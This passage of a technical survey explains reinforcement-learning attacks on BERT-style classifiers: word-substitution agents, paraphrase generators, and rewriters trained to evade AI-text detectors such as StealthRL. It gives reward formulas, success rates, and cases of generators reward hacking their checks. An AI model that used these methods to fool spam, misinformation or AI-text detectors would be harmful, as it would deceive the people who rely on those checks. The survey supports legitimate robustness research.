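Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making*, present SDM-ATTACK, whose policy reads the text before choosing a word. BERT converts the current text into a vector $h_i$ for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The attacker attaches a second vector $b_i$, filled with ones if it may still change the word and with zeros if it may not. Words it has already changed, very common words and punctuation are off limits. One layer of adjustable weights $W$, with a constant $c$, turns each pair of vectors into a score, and the scores into probabilities:

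$$p(i \mid x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(W[h_i; b_i] + c\big)$$

The attacker draws a word at random according to these probabilities during training, and takes the most probable word during an attack. Fang and colleagues call this part of the attacker the word finder. It rereads the text after each replacement, so an early change can affect which word it picks next, whereas TextFooler fixes its order of words at the start.

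The reward combines attack progress with penalties for worse writing and lost similarity:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{att}} - r_t^{\text{flu}} - 0.2\, r_t^{\text{sim}}$$

The first term is 1 if the label flips and −1 if the attack ends without flipping it. At every other step, it is the fall in the victim's confidence since the previous text, as in XARELLO. The second term measures how much less predictable the text has become to GPT-2, a language model used to measure fluency. The third is the loss of similarity to the original. If a replacement lowers the victim's confidence by 0.20, raises GPT-2's average error by 0.05 and reduces the similarity by 0.05, the reward is $0.20 - 0.05 - 0.01 = 0.14$. The word finder learns from these rewards through REINFORCE, with a discount factor of 0.9.

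In 2020, *Learning to Attack*, by Zang and colleagues, modeled an attack on pretrained language models as a sequence of decisions about which word to change and what to replace it with. Fang and colleagues incorrectly describe their own method, SDM-ATTACK, as the first to their knowledge to do this. They cite the earlier swarm search by Zang's group, but not *Learning to Attack*. SDM-ATTACK adds to this approach a policy that reads the whole current text and a reward that includes fluency and similarity.

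### How much does the word finder contribute?

SDM-ATTACK learns only which word to change. To replace it, the attacker takes up to 50 synonyms, tries each one in the text, and keeps the one with the highest immediate reward. TextFooler makes the same kind of greedy choice.

Two comparisons help to isolate the word finder. TextFooler draws on the same kind of synonyms as the standard version of SDM-ATTACK. Fang and colleagues also built a version that takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions, as BERT-ATTACK does. The success rates against BERT classifiers, in percent, were:

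| Texts | TextFooler | SDM-ATTACK with synonyms | BERT-ATTACK | SDM-ATTACK with BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 90.5 | 95.8 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| IMDB reviews | 88.7 | 91.4 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| AG News items | 66.2 | 77.9 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| Film-review sentences | 80.5 | 85.6 | 83.2 | 84.3 |

Gains with the learned order range from 3 to 12 points when the substitutes are synonyms, and from 0.2 to 1.6 points when they are BERT's predictions. Each test used 1,000 texts, so chance alone could produce a gap of about a point. Fang and colleagues say the BERT improvement "is not particularly obvious", and suggest that the agent has more trouble learning when the available substitutes change with the text.

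The standard version had the highest success rate on all six datasets, though it beat the best older attack by only 1.2 and 0.6 points on the two entailment datasets. It usually changed no more words than its competitors.

The word finder's clearest advantage should be that it needs fewer queries, because it ranks words without querying the victim. Fang and colleagues don't report query counts, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. An IMDB review averages 215 words, and SDM-ATTACK changed 4.1% of them in successful attacks, or about nine words. Trying 50 synonyms for each would take at most 450 queries, nearly the same as BERT-ATTACK's average and less than half of TextFooler's. On Yelp, the same calculation gives up to about 620 queries, more than twice BERT-ATTACK's average. Successful attacks probably take fewer queries than these estimates, because SDM-ATTACK discards synonyms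 with the wrong part of speech or too distant a meaning, but failed attacks can take many more.

Ranking words without querying the victim model saves about one query per word, so it matters most on long texts. This fits the running times that Fang and colleagues measured on IMDB. As reviews got longer, running time stayed roughly level for SDM-ATTACK but rose steeply for TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK.

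Training reduces the saving. The agent learns from 2,500 texts per dataset, which takes between 2 and 16 hours. Fang and colleagues consider this time negligible for large batches. If training used 450 queries on each of 2,500 IMDB reviews, it would need about 1.1 million queries. The trained agent saves roughly 215 ranking queries per review, so the attacker would have to process more than 5,000 reviews to make up for the training queries. Fewer synonyms per word would lower that number, and repeated passes over the training texts would raise it.

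*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Example Attack against BERT* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) includes the number of queries per word of text in the reward. The attack first ranks words with LIME, which deletes random groups of words, sends each shortened text to the victim, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. An agent then marks which words to replace. Its reward also depends on the fall in the victim's confidence, the altered text's similarity to the original, and the share of words changed.

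Compared with a version of the attack without reinforcement learning, the agent reduced the average number of queries from 742 to 367 on IMDB reviews and from 387 to 210 on AG News items. It made little difference on fake-news articles (2,811 queries with the agent, 2,981 without) and almost none on Yelp reviews (360 with, 352 without). On the fake-news articles, BERT-ATTACK needed only a little over half as many queries as the learned attack, but it left the victim with 15.5% accuracy, compared with 2.6%. Gao, Gu and colleagues don't say how many texts or queries they used for training, so the total number of queries is unknown.

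### What carries over to another dataset?

A policy that works on new film reviews may have learned about one victim, about film reviews, or about sentiment in general. Fang and colleagues tested this by training a word finder on each of four datasets and using it on the others. They also ran a word finder with random weights and no training. Each row shows where the policy learned, each column shows where it attacked, and the numbers are success rates in percent:

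| Training data | Yelp reviews | IMDB reviews | Film-review sentences | AG News items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 87.6 | 85.8 | 40.5 | 43.6 |
| IMDB reviews | 82.9 | 89.3 | 51.4 | 43.4 |
| Film-review sentences | 81.8 | 88.2 | 66.5 | 39.6 |
| AG News items | 62.4 | 59.2 | 29.9 | 53.2 |
| None (random weights) | 58.9 | 56.1 | 27.8 | 38.3 |

Even on matching data, the rates are lower than in the main experiments (87.6% instead of 95.8% on Yelp), presumably because the settings differed. In the last row, an untrained word finder still fooled the victim on 59% of the Yelp reviews and 56% of the IMDB reviews. On long texts, then, the greedy choice among up to 50 synonyms accounts for most of the attack's success, even when the attacker chooses poor words to replace.

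Fang and colleagues point out that every transferred policy beat the untrained one, but the margins vary widely. On IMDB, the policy trained on IMDB itself added 33 points, the one trained on the film-review sentences added 32, the one trained on Yelp added 30, and the one trained on AG News added only 3. On AG News, the three sentiment policies added between 1 and 5 points, while the policy trained on AG News added 15.

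The word finder therefore seems to learn mainly which words matter for sentiment, and only a little that helps attack classifiers in general. The victim also changed with the dataset, since sentiment and news classifiers have different labels. The Yelp policy did so well against the IMDB victim that much of what it had learned can't have been specific to the Yelp victim. This also complicates Maimon and Rokach's result, because a policy that succeeds on new texts may have found a flaw in its victim, or it may have learned only that words like "great" and "awful" determine the sentiment of a review.

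Other experiments keep the dataset fixed and change the victim. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) trains TPRL, an attacker that paraphrases whole texts, against one classifier, then uses the paraphrases as extra training data for others. The paper describes the policy as remarkably universal. On SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment, the accuracy of the large version of BERT rose by 1.1 to 1.6 points, whichever of five classifiers the policy had trained against. For the smaller version, the change ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.6. These results measure only indirectly whether the attack transfers, because paraphrases can be useful training data without fooling the new classifier.

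*ATTEXPLAINER* (Niu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) goes furthest in removing the text from the policy's input. Its agent receives only simple statistics, such as averages and histograms, of the victim's attention matrix, a table of how strongly the victim draws on each token when it processes another. Because the agent receives no words, it could in principle work on any text. It uses Q-learning to choose which token to hide behind a placeholder next. The method needs the victim's internal attention values, so it isn't a black-box attack. It also removes words instead of replacing them. On SST-2 it hid 44% of the tokens, and a sentence with that much missing may no longer have its original label.

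The agent needed few queries, on average about 5 on a dataset of emotional messages and 20 on SST-2. An agent trained on an entailment dataset flipped 88.0% of the victim's answers on SST-2, compared with 88.3% for an agent trained on SST-2 itself. But when Niu and colleagues replaced the attention matrix with random numbers on the emotion dataset, the success rate hardly changed, although the agent hid more tokens. If an agent can flip most answers without useful information about the victim, a high success rate on a new dataset is weak evidence that what it learned transferred.

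## How can a model learn to rewrite a whole text so that a classifier errs?

The attackers in the previous sections mostly choose changes from a fixed set, such as a list of synonyms, and leave the rest of the text alone. A text generator writes the whole text again, so it can also reorder a sentence or split it in two. The generator is then the policy. It reads the original text $x$ and writes a new text $x'$ one token at a time, and each token is an action. The log-probability of a rewrite with $T$ tokens is a sum:

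$$\log \pi(x' \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(x'_t \mid x'_1, \dots, x'_{t-1}, x)$$

The attacker sends only finished texts to the victim classifier, so it receives a reward only at the end of each text. REINFORCE applies that reward equally to every token, whether or not the token helped cause the error.

After training, a generator can rewrite a new text without querying the victim. However, while an attacker that swaps three words in a review leaves the rest unchanged, a generator can write anything, so the reward or earlier training has to keep its output close to the original.

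### The victim as a discriminator

Wong (2017) based *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces fake data while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell it from real data. The generator usually improves by following the discriminator's gradients, but this doesn't work for text because words are discrete. Earlier research on dialogue had instead used the discriminator's score as a reward for REINFORCE. Wong replaced the discriminator with the victim classifier and left it unchanged throughout training.

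The victim was a spam filter, and the generator had to rewrite spam so that the filter would accept it:

$$r = \lambda\, P(\text{not spam} \mid x') + (1-\lambda)\cos\big(J(x), J(x')\big)$$

$J$ is a network that Wong trained to compress emails into vectors and reproduce the emails from them. The generator started as a copy of this network, so at first it roughly repeated its input. The formula applies only to victim classifiers with two labels.

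Wong used emails from the Enron corporation, cut to 30 tokens each. The filter, a naive Bayes model that weighs the words in a message and ignores their order, was 96.0% accurate. The generator trained on 1,717 spam messages that the filter hadn't been trained on.

The generator learned to replace or delete some words typical of spam, but the classifier still labeled most of the published rewrites as spam. In one, the probability of "not spam" rose ten-thousandfold, from about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ to $4 \times 10^{-10}$, but this added less than a billionth to the reward, so the generator could hardly learn from it. One rewrite got past the classifier, raising the probability from 0.008 to 0.984, but it had become a jumble of job titles.

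The reward was also easy to exploit. A string of words typical of legitimate Enron mail gets a "not spam" probability close to 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the lowest value Wong tried, such a string gets a reward of about 0.5 even if its similarity to the original is zero, the same as an exact copy of the spam. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the string gets 0.95 and the copy 0.05. As training went on, the generator started to write strings of Enron business vocabulary. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing what its designer wanted.

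In every run, the output collapsed into repeated tokens within one to four epochs (passes through the training texts), so Wong couldn't measure a success rate. Training on only the 171 messages that the filter was least sure about produced more sensible substitutions at first, but those runs collapsed too.

### Learning to paraphrase and misspell first

Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, taught their generator to make plausible changes before training it against a victim classifier. They sampled 5 million paraphrase pairs from three collections and added random misspellings to at most 10% of the words. They also included pairs that differed only in spelling. In their example, the input is "movie was good" and the target output is "film is gud".

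The generator handles words and letters separately:

1. An encoder, which is a recurrent network, reads the text as words and as characters and produces a vector for each word.
2. An attention layer combines these vectors into one summary $S$, giving some words more weight than others. Training adjusts the summary so that it predicts the victim's output, which pushes the weight towards words that matter to the victim.
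3. A word decoder writes the new text. At each position $j$, it combines its own state $s_j$, the relevant part of the original $c_j$ and the summary into a "perturbation vector", $v_p = f_p(s_j, c_j, S)$, which carries information about whether to change something there.
4. A character decoder spells out each word, so it can produce misspellings that no vocabulary contains.

The second step gives the generator a built-in substitute model, which imitates the victim's answers but doesn't predict which changes would alter them.

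During pre-training, the word decoder learns to write "film", "is" and a marker for an unknown word, while the character decoder learns to spell "gud". The loss is the sum of the two decoders' errors. This phase doesn't involve fooling a classifier, so Vijayaraghavan and Roy then train the generator with reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding a text that beats the greedy one

For this second phase, they use self-critical training, a form of REINFORCE that Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. The generator writes two versions of each text. For the greedy version $\hat{x}$, it takes the most probable token at every step. For the sampled version $x^s$, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. The greedy version's reward serves as the baseline:

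$$L = -\big(r(x^s) - r(\hat{x})\big) \sum_t \log \pi(x^s_t \mid x^s_1, \dots, x^s_{t-1}, x)$$

Training makes the sampled text more likely if it earns a higher reward than the greedy text, which is what the generator would normally output, and less likely if it earns a lower one. Subtracting the greedy text's reward as a baseline also makes the updates less noisy, and unlike PPO, the method needs no critic. However, *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) reports that a different baseline trains faster and gives better results without extra computation.

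Vijayaraghavan and Roy's reward has three parts:

$$r = R_A + 0.5\,R_S + 0.25\,R_L$$

$R_A$ is 1 minus the victim's probability for the correct label. $R_S$ measures similarity in meaning and $R_L$ similarity in spelling, each computed by a separate network. If the greedy rewrite leaves the victim 70% confident in the correct label, with a similarity of 0.9 in meaning and 0.8 in spelling, its reward is $0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95$. If a sampled rewrite lowers the confidence to 40% and the similarity in meaning to 0.8, its reward is $0.60 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 1.20$. The difference of 0.25 becomes the weight on every token of the sampled text.

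The loss printed in the 2019 paper multiplies the difference in rewards by the log-probability of the greedy text, whereas the standard loss uses the log-probability of the sampled text. The printed version would make the greedy text more likely when it earned a lower reward than the sampled text, and less likely when it earned a higher one. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the surrounding explanation describes the standard method, and a generator trained with the printed loss would hardly have improved as much as this one did.

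These weights don't rule out Wong's problem either. An exact copy of a text that the victim classifies with certainty earns 0.75, while an unrelated text that fools the victim completely can earn 1. A good adversarial example earns more than both, up to 1.75, but the generator has to find one first. Pre-training probably helps, because the generator starts out writing paraphrases. When Vijayaraghavan and Roy gave nearly all the weight to fooling the victim, the output drifted from the original only slowly, which they attribute to the pre-training.

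### How much did reinforcement learning add?

The two victims were convolutional neural networks, which look for short patterns in a text. One read IMDB film reviews as words and was 89.95% accurate. The other read AG News items as characters and was 89.11% accurate. Vijayaraghavan and Roy report each attack's effect as a relative drop in accuracy, from which the remaining accuracy follows. All figures are percentages:

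| Attack | IMDB, relative drop | IMDB, accuracy left | AG News, relative drop | AG News, accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random change to a word | 2.5 | 87.7 | 9.6 | 80.5 |
| Translation into German and back | 25.4 | 67.1 | 22.5 | 69.1 |
| Generator without reinforcement learning | 38.1 | 55.7 | 33.6 | 59.2 |
| DeepWordBug | 68.7 | 28.1 | 65.8 | 30.5 |
| Full generator | 79.4 | 18.5 | 72.2 | 24.8 |

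The third and fifth rows compare the same attacker with and without reinforcement learning, a comparison missing from ReinforceBug's experiments. Training against the victim roughly doubled the drop on both datasets, while most human raters still gave the altered texts their original label.

Imitating the victim mattered less. Without the perturbation vector, which brings the summary into the decoder, the drop was 71.5% on IMDB and 65.9% on AG News. These drops are still far larger than pre-training alone achieved, but only slightly larger than DeepWordBug's on IMDB and no larger on AG News. A decoder that wrote only characters did a little better, with drops of 73.5% and 68.6%.

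Vijayaraghavan and Roy also conclude that character-based classifiers are harder to attack, but their experiment can't show this, because the two classifiers they attacked had different tasks and texts of different lengths. The random changes did more damage to the character-based classifier.

They don't count queries. Self-critical training needs the victim's score for both versions of a text, so each update takes two queries per text.

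### Withholding the reward from invalid paraphrases

In a weighted sum, success against the victim can make up for lost meaning. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, prevent this trade by giving an invalid paraphrase no reward at all. Their generator is T5, a pretrained language model that turns one text into another, in a version already trained to paraphrase. Let $V$ be the fall in the victim's confidence in the correct label. The reward is

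$$r(x, x') = \max\big(0, \min(10,\; 35\,\delta(x,x')\,V)\big)$$

The factor $\delta$ is 1 if the paraphrase passes five checks and 0 if it fails any of them:

- A model that judges entailment gives less than a 20% probability that the paraphrase contradicts the original.
- The cosine similarity of the two sentences' vectors is at least 0.8.
- A model of grammatical acceptability gives the paraphrase at least 50%.
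- The lengths differ by no more than 30 characters.
- The paraphrase doesn't begin or end with a contrast word such as "however" or "nonetheless", unless the original did.

A valid paraphrase that lowers the victim's confidence from 0.95 to 0.80 earns $35 \times 0.15 = 5.25$. An invalid one earns 0, even if it flips the label. The reward is capped at 10 points, and a fall of 0.29 is enough to reach the cap, so a valid paraphrase that lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.65 earns as much as one that flips the label. Roth and colleagues use the share of successful attacks on separate validation texts to decide when to stop training, which may partly make up for this.

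The generator writes one paraphrase of each training text per epoch, and REINFORCE uses an adjusted reward:

$$R = r(x,x') - b(x) - 0.4\,D_{KL}$$

After each epoch, the attacker generates 48 paraphrases of each text, and the baseline $b(x)$ is their average reward. If this average is 3, the valid paraphrase in the example counts as 2.25 and an invalid one as −3, before the last term is applied. The generator therefore becomes less likely to repeat an invalid paraphrase, but only if other paraphrases of the same text have received some reward. The term $D_{KL}$ penalises the generator for moving its probabilities away from those of the original paraphraser, which discourages it from losing the ability to paraphrase.

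Roth and colleagues tested the generator on Rotten Tomatoes, which contains film-review extracts, and Financial PhraseBank, which contains fragments of financial news. After they removed long texts, only 2,972 and 1,370 examples remained for training, and 359 and 159 for testing. The victims were small, fast relatives of BERT and RoBERTa. An attack succeeded if at least one of 48 paraphrases passed the checks and changed the label. The older attacks had to pass the same checks:

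| Attack | Rotten Tomatoes, success (%) | Queries per text | Financial PhraseBank, success (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained paraphraser, best setting | 30.6 | 48 | 21.4 | 48 |
| TextFooler | 67.7 | 52 | 50.9 | 72 |
| Genetic search | 86.9 | 512 | 76.1 | 860 |
| Most thorough search | 93.9 | 976 | 91.2 | 1,331 |
| Trained paraphraser | 85.5 | 48 | 88.1 | 48 |

In the paper's tables, the trained paraphraser did much better than TextFooler for about the same number of queries, scoring 85.5% and 88.1%. But these figures come from the best of three training runs, and results varied widely between runs. The paper's text also gives lower figures, 61.9% and 82.0%, for what appear to be the same results. Both are still far above the untrained paraphraser's, though 61.9% would put the attack behind TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes. On a third dataset, where the task is to classify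 questions by the kind of answer they call for, the attack succeeded against a BERT victim on 95.8% of questions, averaged over three runs, compared with 42.2% for the untrained paraphraser.

The query counts exclude training. If the attacker sends every paraphrase to the victim, one epoch on Rotten Tomatoes takes about 163,000 queries, nearly all of them for the validation texts and the 48 paraphrases used to compute each baseline. The most thorough search needs 928 more queries per text than the trained paraphraser, so the trained paraphraser would have to attack about 176 texts to make up for one epoch of training. Training can last up to 100 epochs, which would take about 17,600 texts to make up for. The attacker could reduce the number of training queries by not sending paraphrases that fail the checks.

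### What the checks let through

On average, 19.6 of the 48 paraphrases succeeded on Rotten Tomatoes and 27.6 on Financial PhraseBank. Many of these successes were nearly the same text. Roth and colleagues print six successful versions of a sentence saying that net sales "decreased" to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million. All six replace "decreased" with "were limited", and they differ mainly in capitals, an added "The" and where the sentence breaks off. Three end at "EUR 59", which gets the earlier figure wrong.

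Three of the paper's authors judged examples that had passed the automatic checks, covering 41 of the financial texts, without knowing which method had produced them. In their judgment, 59% of the trained paraphraser's adversarial examples kept the original label, compared with 50% for the most thorough search and 100% for the untrained paraphraser. Training had therefore pushed the paraphraser towards texts that pass the checks even though human readers think the label has changed.

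In the question dataset, for example, one successful attack changed "Where does one find Rider College?" into "How does one find Rider College?" Roth and colleagues present this rewrite as closer to the original meaning than those of the competing attacks. But the labels describe the expected answer, and the new question asks for a method instead of a place. The correct label has arguably changed, in which case the attack isn't valid, even if the victim is wrong about the new question.

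Roth and colleagues added the last two checks because the generator had exploited the first three. In early experiments, it produced very short sentences and softened reviews with "nonetheless". It also added phone numbers, repeated phrases and switched languages mid-sentence, but they wrote no separate rules against these. Such a list grows by trial and error, and with each new victim, the generator could earn reward for a trick that the list doesn't cover.

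A master's thesis at Boise State University, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning Approach to Attack Automatic Fake News Detectors*, also combines T5 with reinforcement learning. Its generator was more effective than the leading text-based attack against the leading text-based fake-news classifier. However, the thesis reports that the generator still struggled to produce articles that could get past another detection system or a human reader. This fits the other results, since a reward based on one classifier doesn't directly train a generator to fool other classifiers or people. Attackers can also ask a general-purpose language model for rewrites without training it on the victim, as in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024).

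### Rewriters trained against AI-text detectors

Most recent work on rewriters trained with reinforcement learning attacks classifiers that label texts as human-written or machine-written. This task is easier for the attacker in one respect, because rewriting can't change the true label. A machine-written text remains machine-written however badly a program rewrites it. But the rewrite is of little use if it loses the original meaning.

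In *Detection Avoidance Techniques for Large Language Models*, Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write tweets that a BERT detector would accept as human. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of machine texts it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.94 to 0.09. The models write new tweets or complete the opening words of real ones, so the outputs aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, but the reward resembles that of Roth and colleagues. If a tweet breaks any of about a dozen rules on things like repeated words, emojis or grammar, the model gets a penalty instead of the reward for fooling the detector. Schneider and colleagues also added rules one by one after reading what the models had produced. They warn that if thresholds are very strict, a model may never receive a positive reward and so have nothing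 to learn from.

*AuthorMist* (2025) does rewrite existing texts. It trains a paraphraser with 3 billion parameters, using the scores of commercial detectors as rewards, and reports a similarity to the originals above 0.94. The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes the idea behind self-critical training a step further. The generator writes a group of rewrites of the same text, and each rewrite's reward $R_g$ is compared with the group's mean $\bar{R}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

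$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Rewrites with a positive $A_g$ become more likely and the others less likely, so GRPO needs neither a critic nor a separate greedy version.

*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) uses GRPO with groups of eight to train a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite 10,000 machine-written texts. The reward combines the scores of two detectors, RoBERTa and Fast-DetectGPT, with a small bonus for similarity to the original. Two other detectors, Binoculars and MAGE, are not used in training. The training detectors score 240,000 rewrites over three epochs, but the trained model then rewrites each text once, without querying a detector.

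Ranganath and Ramesh set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 1% of human texts. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts that each detector then missed. The last column gives the average probability, according to an entailment model, that the original and the rewrite imply each other:

| Rewriter | RoBERTa | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | MAGE | Mutual entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
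| None | 79.7 | 61.2 | 63.3 | 15.7 | 0.991 |
| Plain paraphrase | 88.9 | 85.2 | 84.2 | 28.0 | 0.967 |
| Best of four paraphrases | 94.2 | 90.8 | 94.9 | 33.4 | 0.965 |
| Trained on RoBERTa only | 94.4 | 93.3 | 96.4 | 34.9 | 0.829 |
| Trained on two detectors | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 91.1 | 0.316 |

StealthRL's average success rate, in the last row, is 97.6%. But 55% of the texts already passed unaltered, because three of the four detectors miss most machine-written texts at this threshold. MAGE, the fourth, gives better evidence that the rewriting works, because it missed only 15.7% of the unaltered texts but 91.1% of StealthRL's rewrites, although the generator had never trained against it.

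AuthorMist, in the fourth row, evaded the detectors only slightly more often than the third row's method, which writes four ordinary paraphrases and keeps the one that RoBERTa scores as most human, and it preserved less of the meaning. In this comparison, reinforcement learning improved evasion a lot only where the rewrites lost most of their fidelity. StealthRL's bonus for similarity was too small to prevent this loss. Its rewrites had an average cosine similarity of 0.901 to the originals, compared with 0.974 for plain paraphrases, and with a weight of 0.1 this difference lowers the reward by less than 0.01.

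On StealthRL's rewrites, Binoculars gave a machine-written text a higher machine score than a human one only 5.5% of the time, whereas random guessing would give 50%. It could still tell the two kinds of text apart very well, but it ranked them the wrong way round. Ranganath and Ramesh say that the attack pushed Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT close to random chance, but these figures suggest otherwise. The rewrites were also far less predictable to GPT-2 than the originals, and both detectors treat predictable text as a sign of a machine. A detector that also flagged texts with unusually low machine scores might therefore catch many of these rewrites, at least until an attacker trained against that rule as well.

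*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes SHADE, which uses GRPO to train a language model against a stand-in detector. The model achieved high evasion rates by writing more simply rather than imitating elaborate human prose. SHADE worked much less well with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added weights, than with training of the whole model. StealthRL used LoRA and still evaded nearly every detector, so LoRA may be enough for some combinations of generator and detector.

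## How does XARELLO learn a victim's weaknesses, and what does it gain?

XARELLO learns the weaknesses of a single victim classifier before it attacks new texts. Unlike a generator such as StealthRL, it can only replace one token at a time with a candidate from a short list. In the adaptation phase, it attacks a few thousand practice texts and uses the victim's outputs to train a Q-function. In the attack phase, Przybyła and colleagues freeze the Q-function and use it to attack new texts.

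### What the attacker can do, and what it earns

XARELLO handles texts of up to 512 tokens. For each token, a copy of BERT supplies the 20 most likely replacements at that position, excluding the original. These candidates tend to fit the sentence but may not mean the same as the word they replace. In "Drinking orange juice causes DEATH!", "prevents" might fit in place of "causes" as well as "provokes" does.

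An action $(j, k)$ puts candidate $k$ at position $j$, and the state is the current text plus the victim's verdict $f(x)$ on the original text $x$. The verdict is 1 for "non-credible" and 0 for "credible", and $f_p$ is the victim's probability for "non-credible". When an action turns the text $x^{(t-1)}$ into $x^{(t)}$, the reward has three cases:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the label flips} \\ -1 & \text{if position } j \text{ holds no word} \\ \big[f_p(x^{(t)}) - f_p(x^{(t-1)})\big]\,\big[1 - 2f(x)\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

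The second case covers the markers that BERT needs at the start and end of a text, and the padding added to short texts. In the third case, the factor $1 - 2f(x)$ is −1 for a text that the victim classified as non-credible and 1 for a text that it classified as credible, so progress towards changing the victim's decision always gets a positive reward.

The graded rewards are small compared with the reward of 1 for a flip. If the victim starts out 90% confident, its confidence can fall by at most 40 percentage points before the label changes, so the graded rewards add up to at most 0.40. Unlike SDM-ATTACK's reward, XARELLO's has no term for meaning or fluency. XARELLO relies instead on plausible candidates and on stopping as soon as the label flips.

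### How the network values a change

The Q-function is a neural network that computes the value of an action in four steps:

1. BERT reads the current text and produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token. The vector depends on the whole text, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences.
2. The network joins the vector for position $j$ to a vector of 300 numbers for candidate $k$. The second vector comes from fastText, a collection of ready-made word vectors, and is the same in every sentence.
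3. A layer of weights reduces these 1,068 numbers to eight and sets any negative ones to zero.
4. One of two output layers, called heads, turns the eight numbers into the estimate $Q(s, a)$. One head is for texts that the victim called credible, and the other is for texts that it called non-credible.

The attacker needs two heads because a replacement that makes a text look more credible helps the attack on one kind of text and hurts it on the other. Both heads use the same eight numbers, so training on either kind of text can improve the layers they share.

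The layers added to BERT have $(1068 \times 8 + 8) + 2 \times (8 + 1) = 8{,}570$ weights, compared with 110 million in BERT itself. In one pass, the network estimates the value of every possible action, up to $512 \times 20 = 10{,}240$ of them, without querying the victim. It therefore chooses both the position and the replacement, whereas SDM-ATTACK's network chooses only the position.

### Learning from one victim

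Suppose the victim is 90% confident that the orange-juice sentence is non-credible, and replacing "causes" with "provokes" lowers this to 70%. The reward is

$$r = (0.70 - 0.90)(1 - 2 \times 1) = 0.20.$$

The network then values every possible next action in the new text. If the highest value is 0.40, the target for the action just taken is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') = 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.40.$$

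If the network had valued this action at 0.25, training would move that value up towards 0.40. Half of this target is the reward that the replacement earned, and the other half is estimated credit for what the replacement makes possible. The estimate is often wrong early in training, but it improves as the attacker finds real flips, which have a target of 1.

During adaptation, the attacker gets five episodes of up to five steps on each text, and it makes 20 passes through the practice texts. Its actions are all random at first, but the share of random actions falls steadily to 10% over the first six passes and stays there.

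XARELLO stores up to 4,000 past steps. After every 16 new steps, it updates the network using 16 stored steps chosen at random. Consecutive steps usually come from the same text and differ by a word or two, so a random draw gives the network more varied examples.

Two rules override the network's values. Any action on a marker or padding gets a value of −1, and any action the attacker has already used on the current text gets a lower value than the network gave it. Przybyła and colleagues describe both rules as shortcuts to what the network would eventually have learned. That's doubtful for the second rule, because the state contains no record of earlier episodes. Without this rule, a frozen network that always took the highest-valued action would repeat the same episode each time the text was reset.

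The paper says the second rule reduces the value "by a factor of −0.1", which could mean multiplying it by −0.1 or subtracting 0.1. Multiplication would turn a value of 0.40 into −0.04 and practically rule out a repeat. Subtraction would leave it at 0.30, which might still be the highest value available.

After each epoch, Przybyła and colleagues test the network on 400 held-out texts, without random actions or further training. They count the attacker's steps over five episodes, which can range from 5, if the first change always succeeds, to 25. They keep the version of the network that needed the fewest steps. The step count fell about as much on the held-out texts as on the practice texts, so what the network learned also applied to new texts. Progress slowed towards the end of the 20 epochs.

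### Using what it learned

In the attack phase, the network stays fixed and the attacker always takes the highest-valued action. It starts with many short episodes and moves on to fewer, longer ones:

| Stage | Episodes | Steps per episode | Steps per episode for rumour threads and news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 2 | 25 | 125 |
| 4 | 1 | 50 | 250 |

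Each stage allows up to 50 steps, or 250 for long texts, so the whole attack allows up to 200 or 1,000. The attack ends as soon as the label flips. Because short episodes come first, the attacker looks for solutions that need few changes before trying those that need more.

Each replacement stays in the text until the episode ends or the attacker changes the same position again, even if it raised the victim's confidence in its original answer. TextFooler would discard such a replacement. XARELLO chooses its next action based on the current text, the original verdict and the list of actions already used, but not the victim's latest score. The attack phase therefore appears to need only the victim's labels, although training needs its scores.

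### Four tasks, three victims and one score

Przybyła and colleagues tested XARELLO on the four tasks in BODEGA. The average lengths come from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*:

| Task | What the classifier reads | What counts as non-credible | Average words | Practice texts | Attack texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | One sentence from a news article | It uses a propaganda technique, such as flag-waving | 24 | 2,920 | 416 |
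| Fact-checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | The evidence refutes the claim | 41 | 3,200 | 405 |
| Rumours | A Twitter post and its replies | The first post spreads a rumour | 320 | 1,670 | 415 |
| News bias | A news article | It comes from a hyperpartisan source | 709 | 3,200 | 400 |

The attacker may change any part of the input, including the evidence in fact-checking and other people's replies in a rumour thread.

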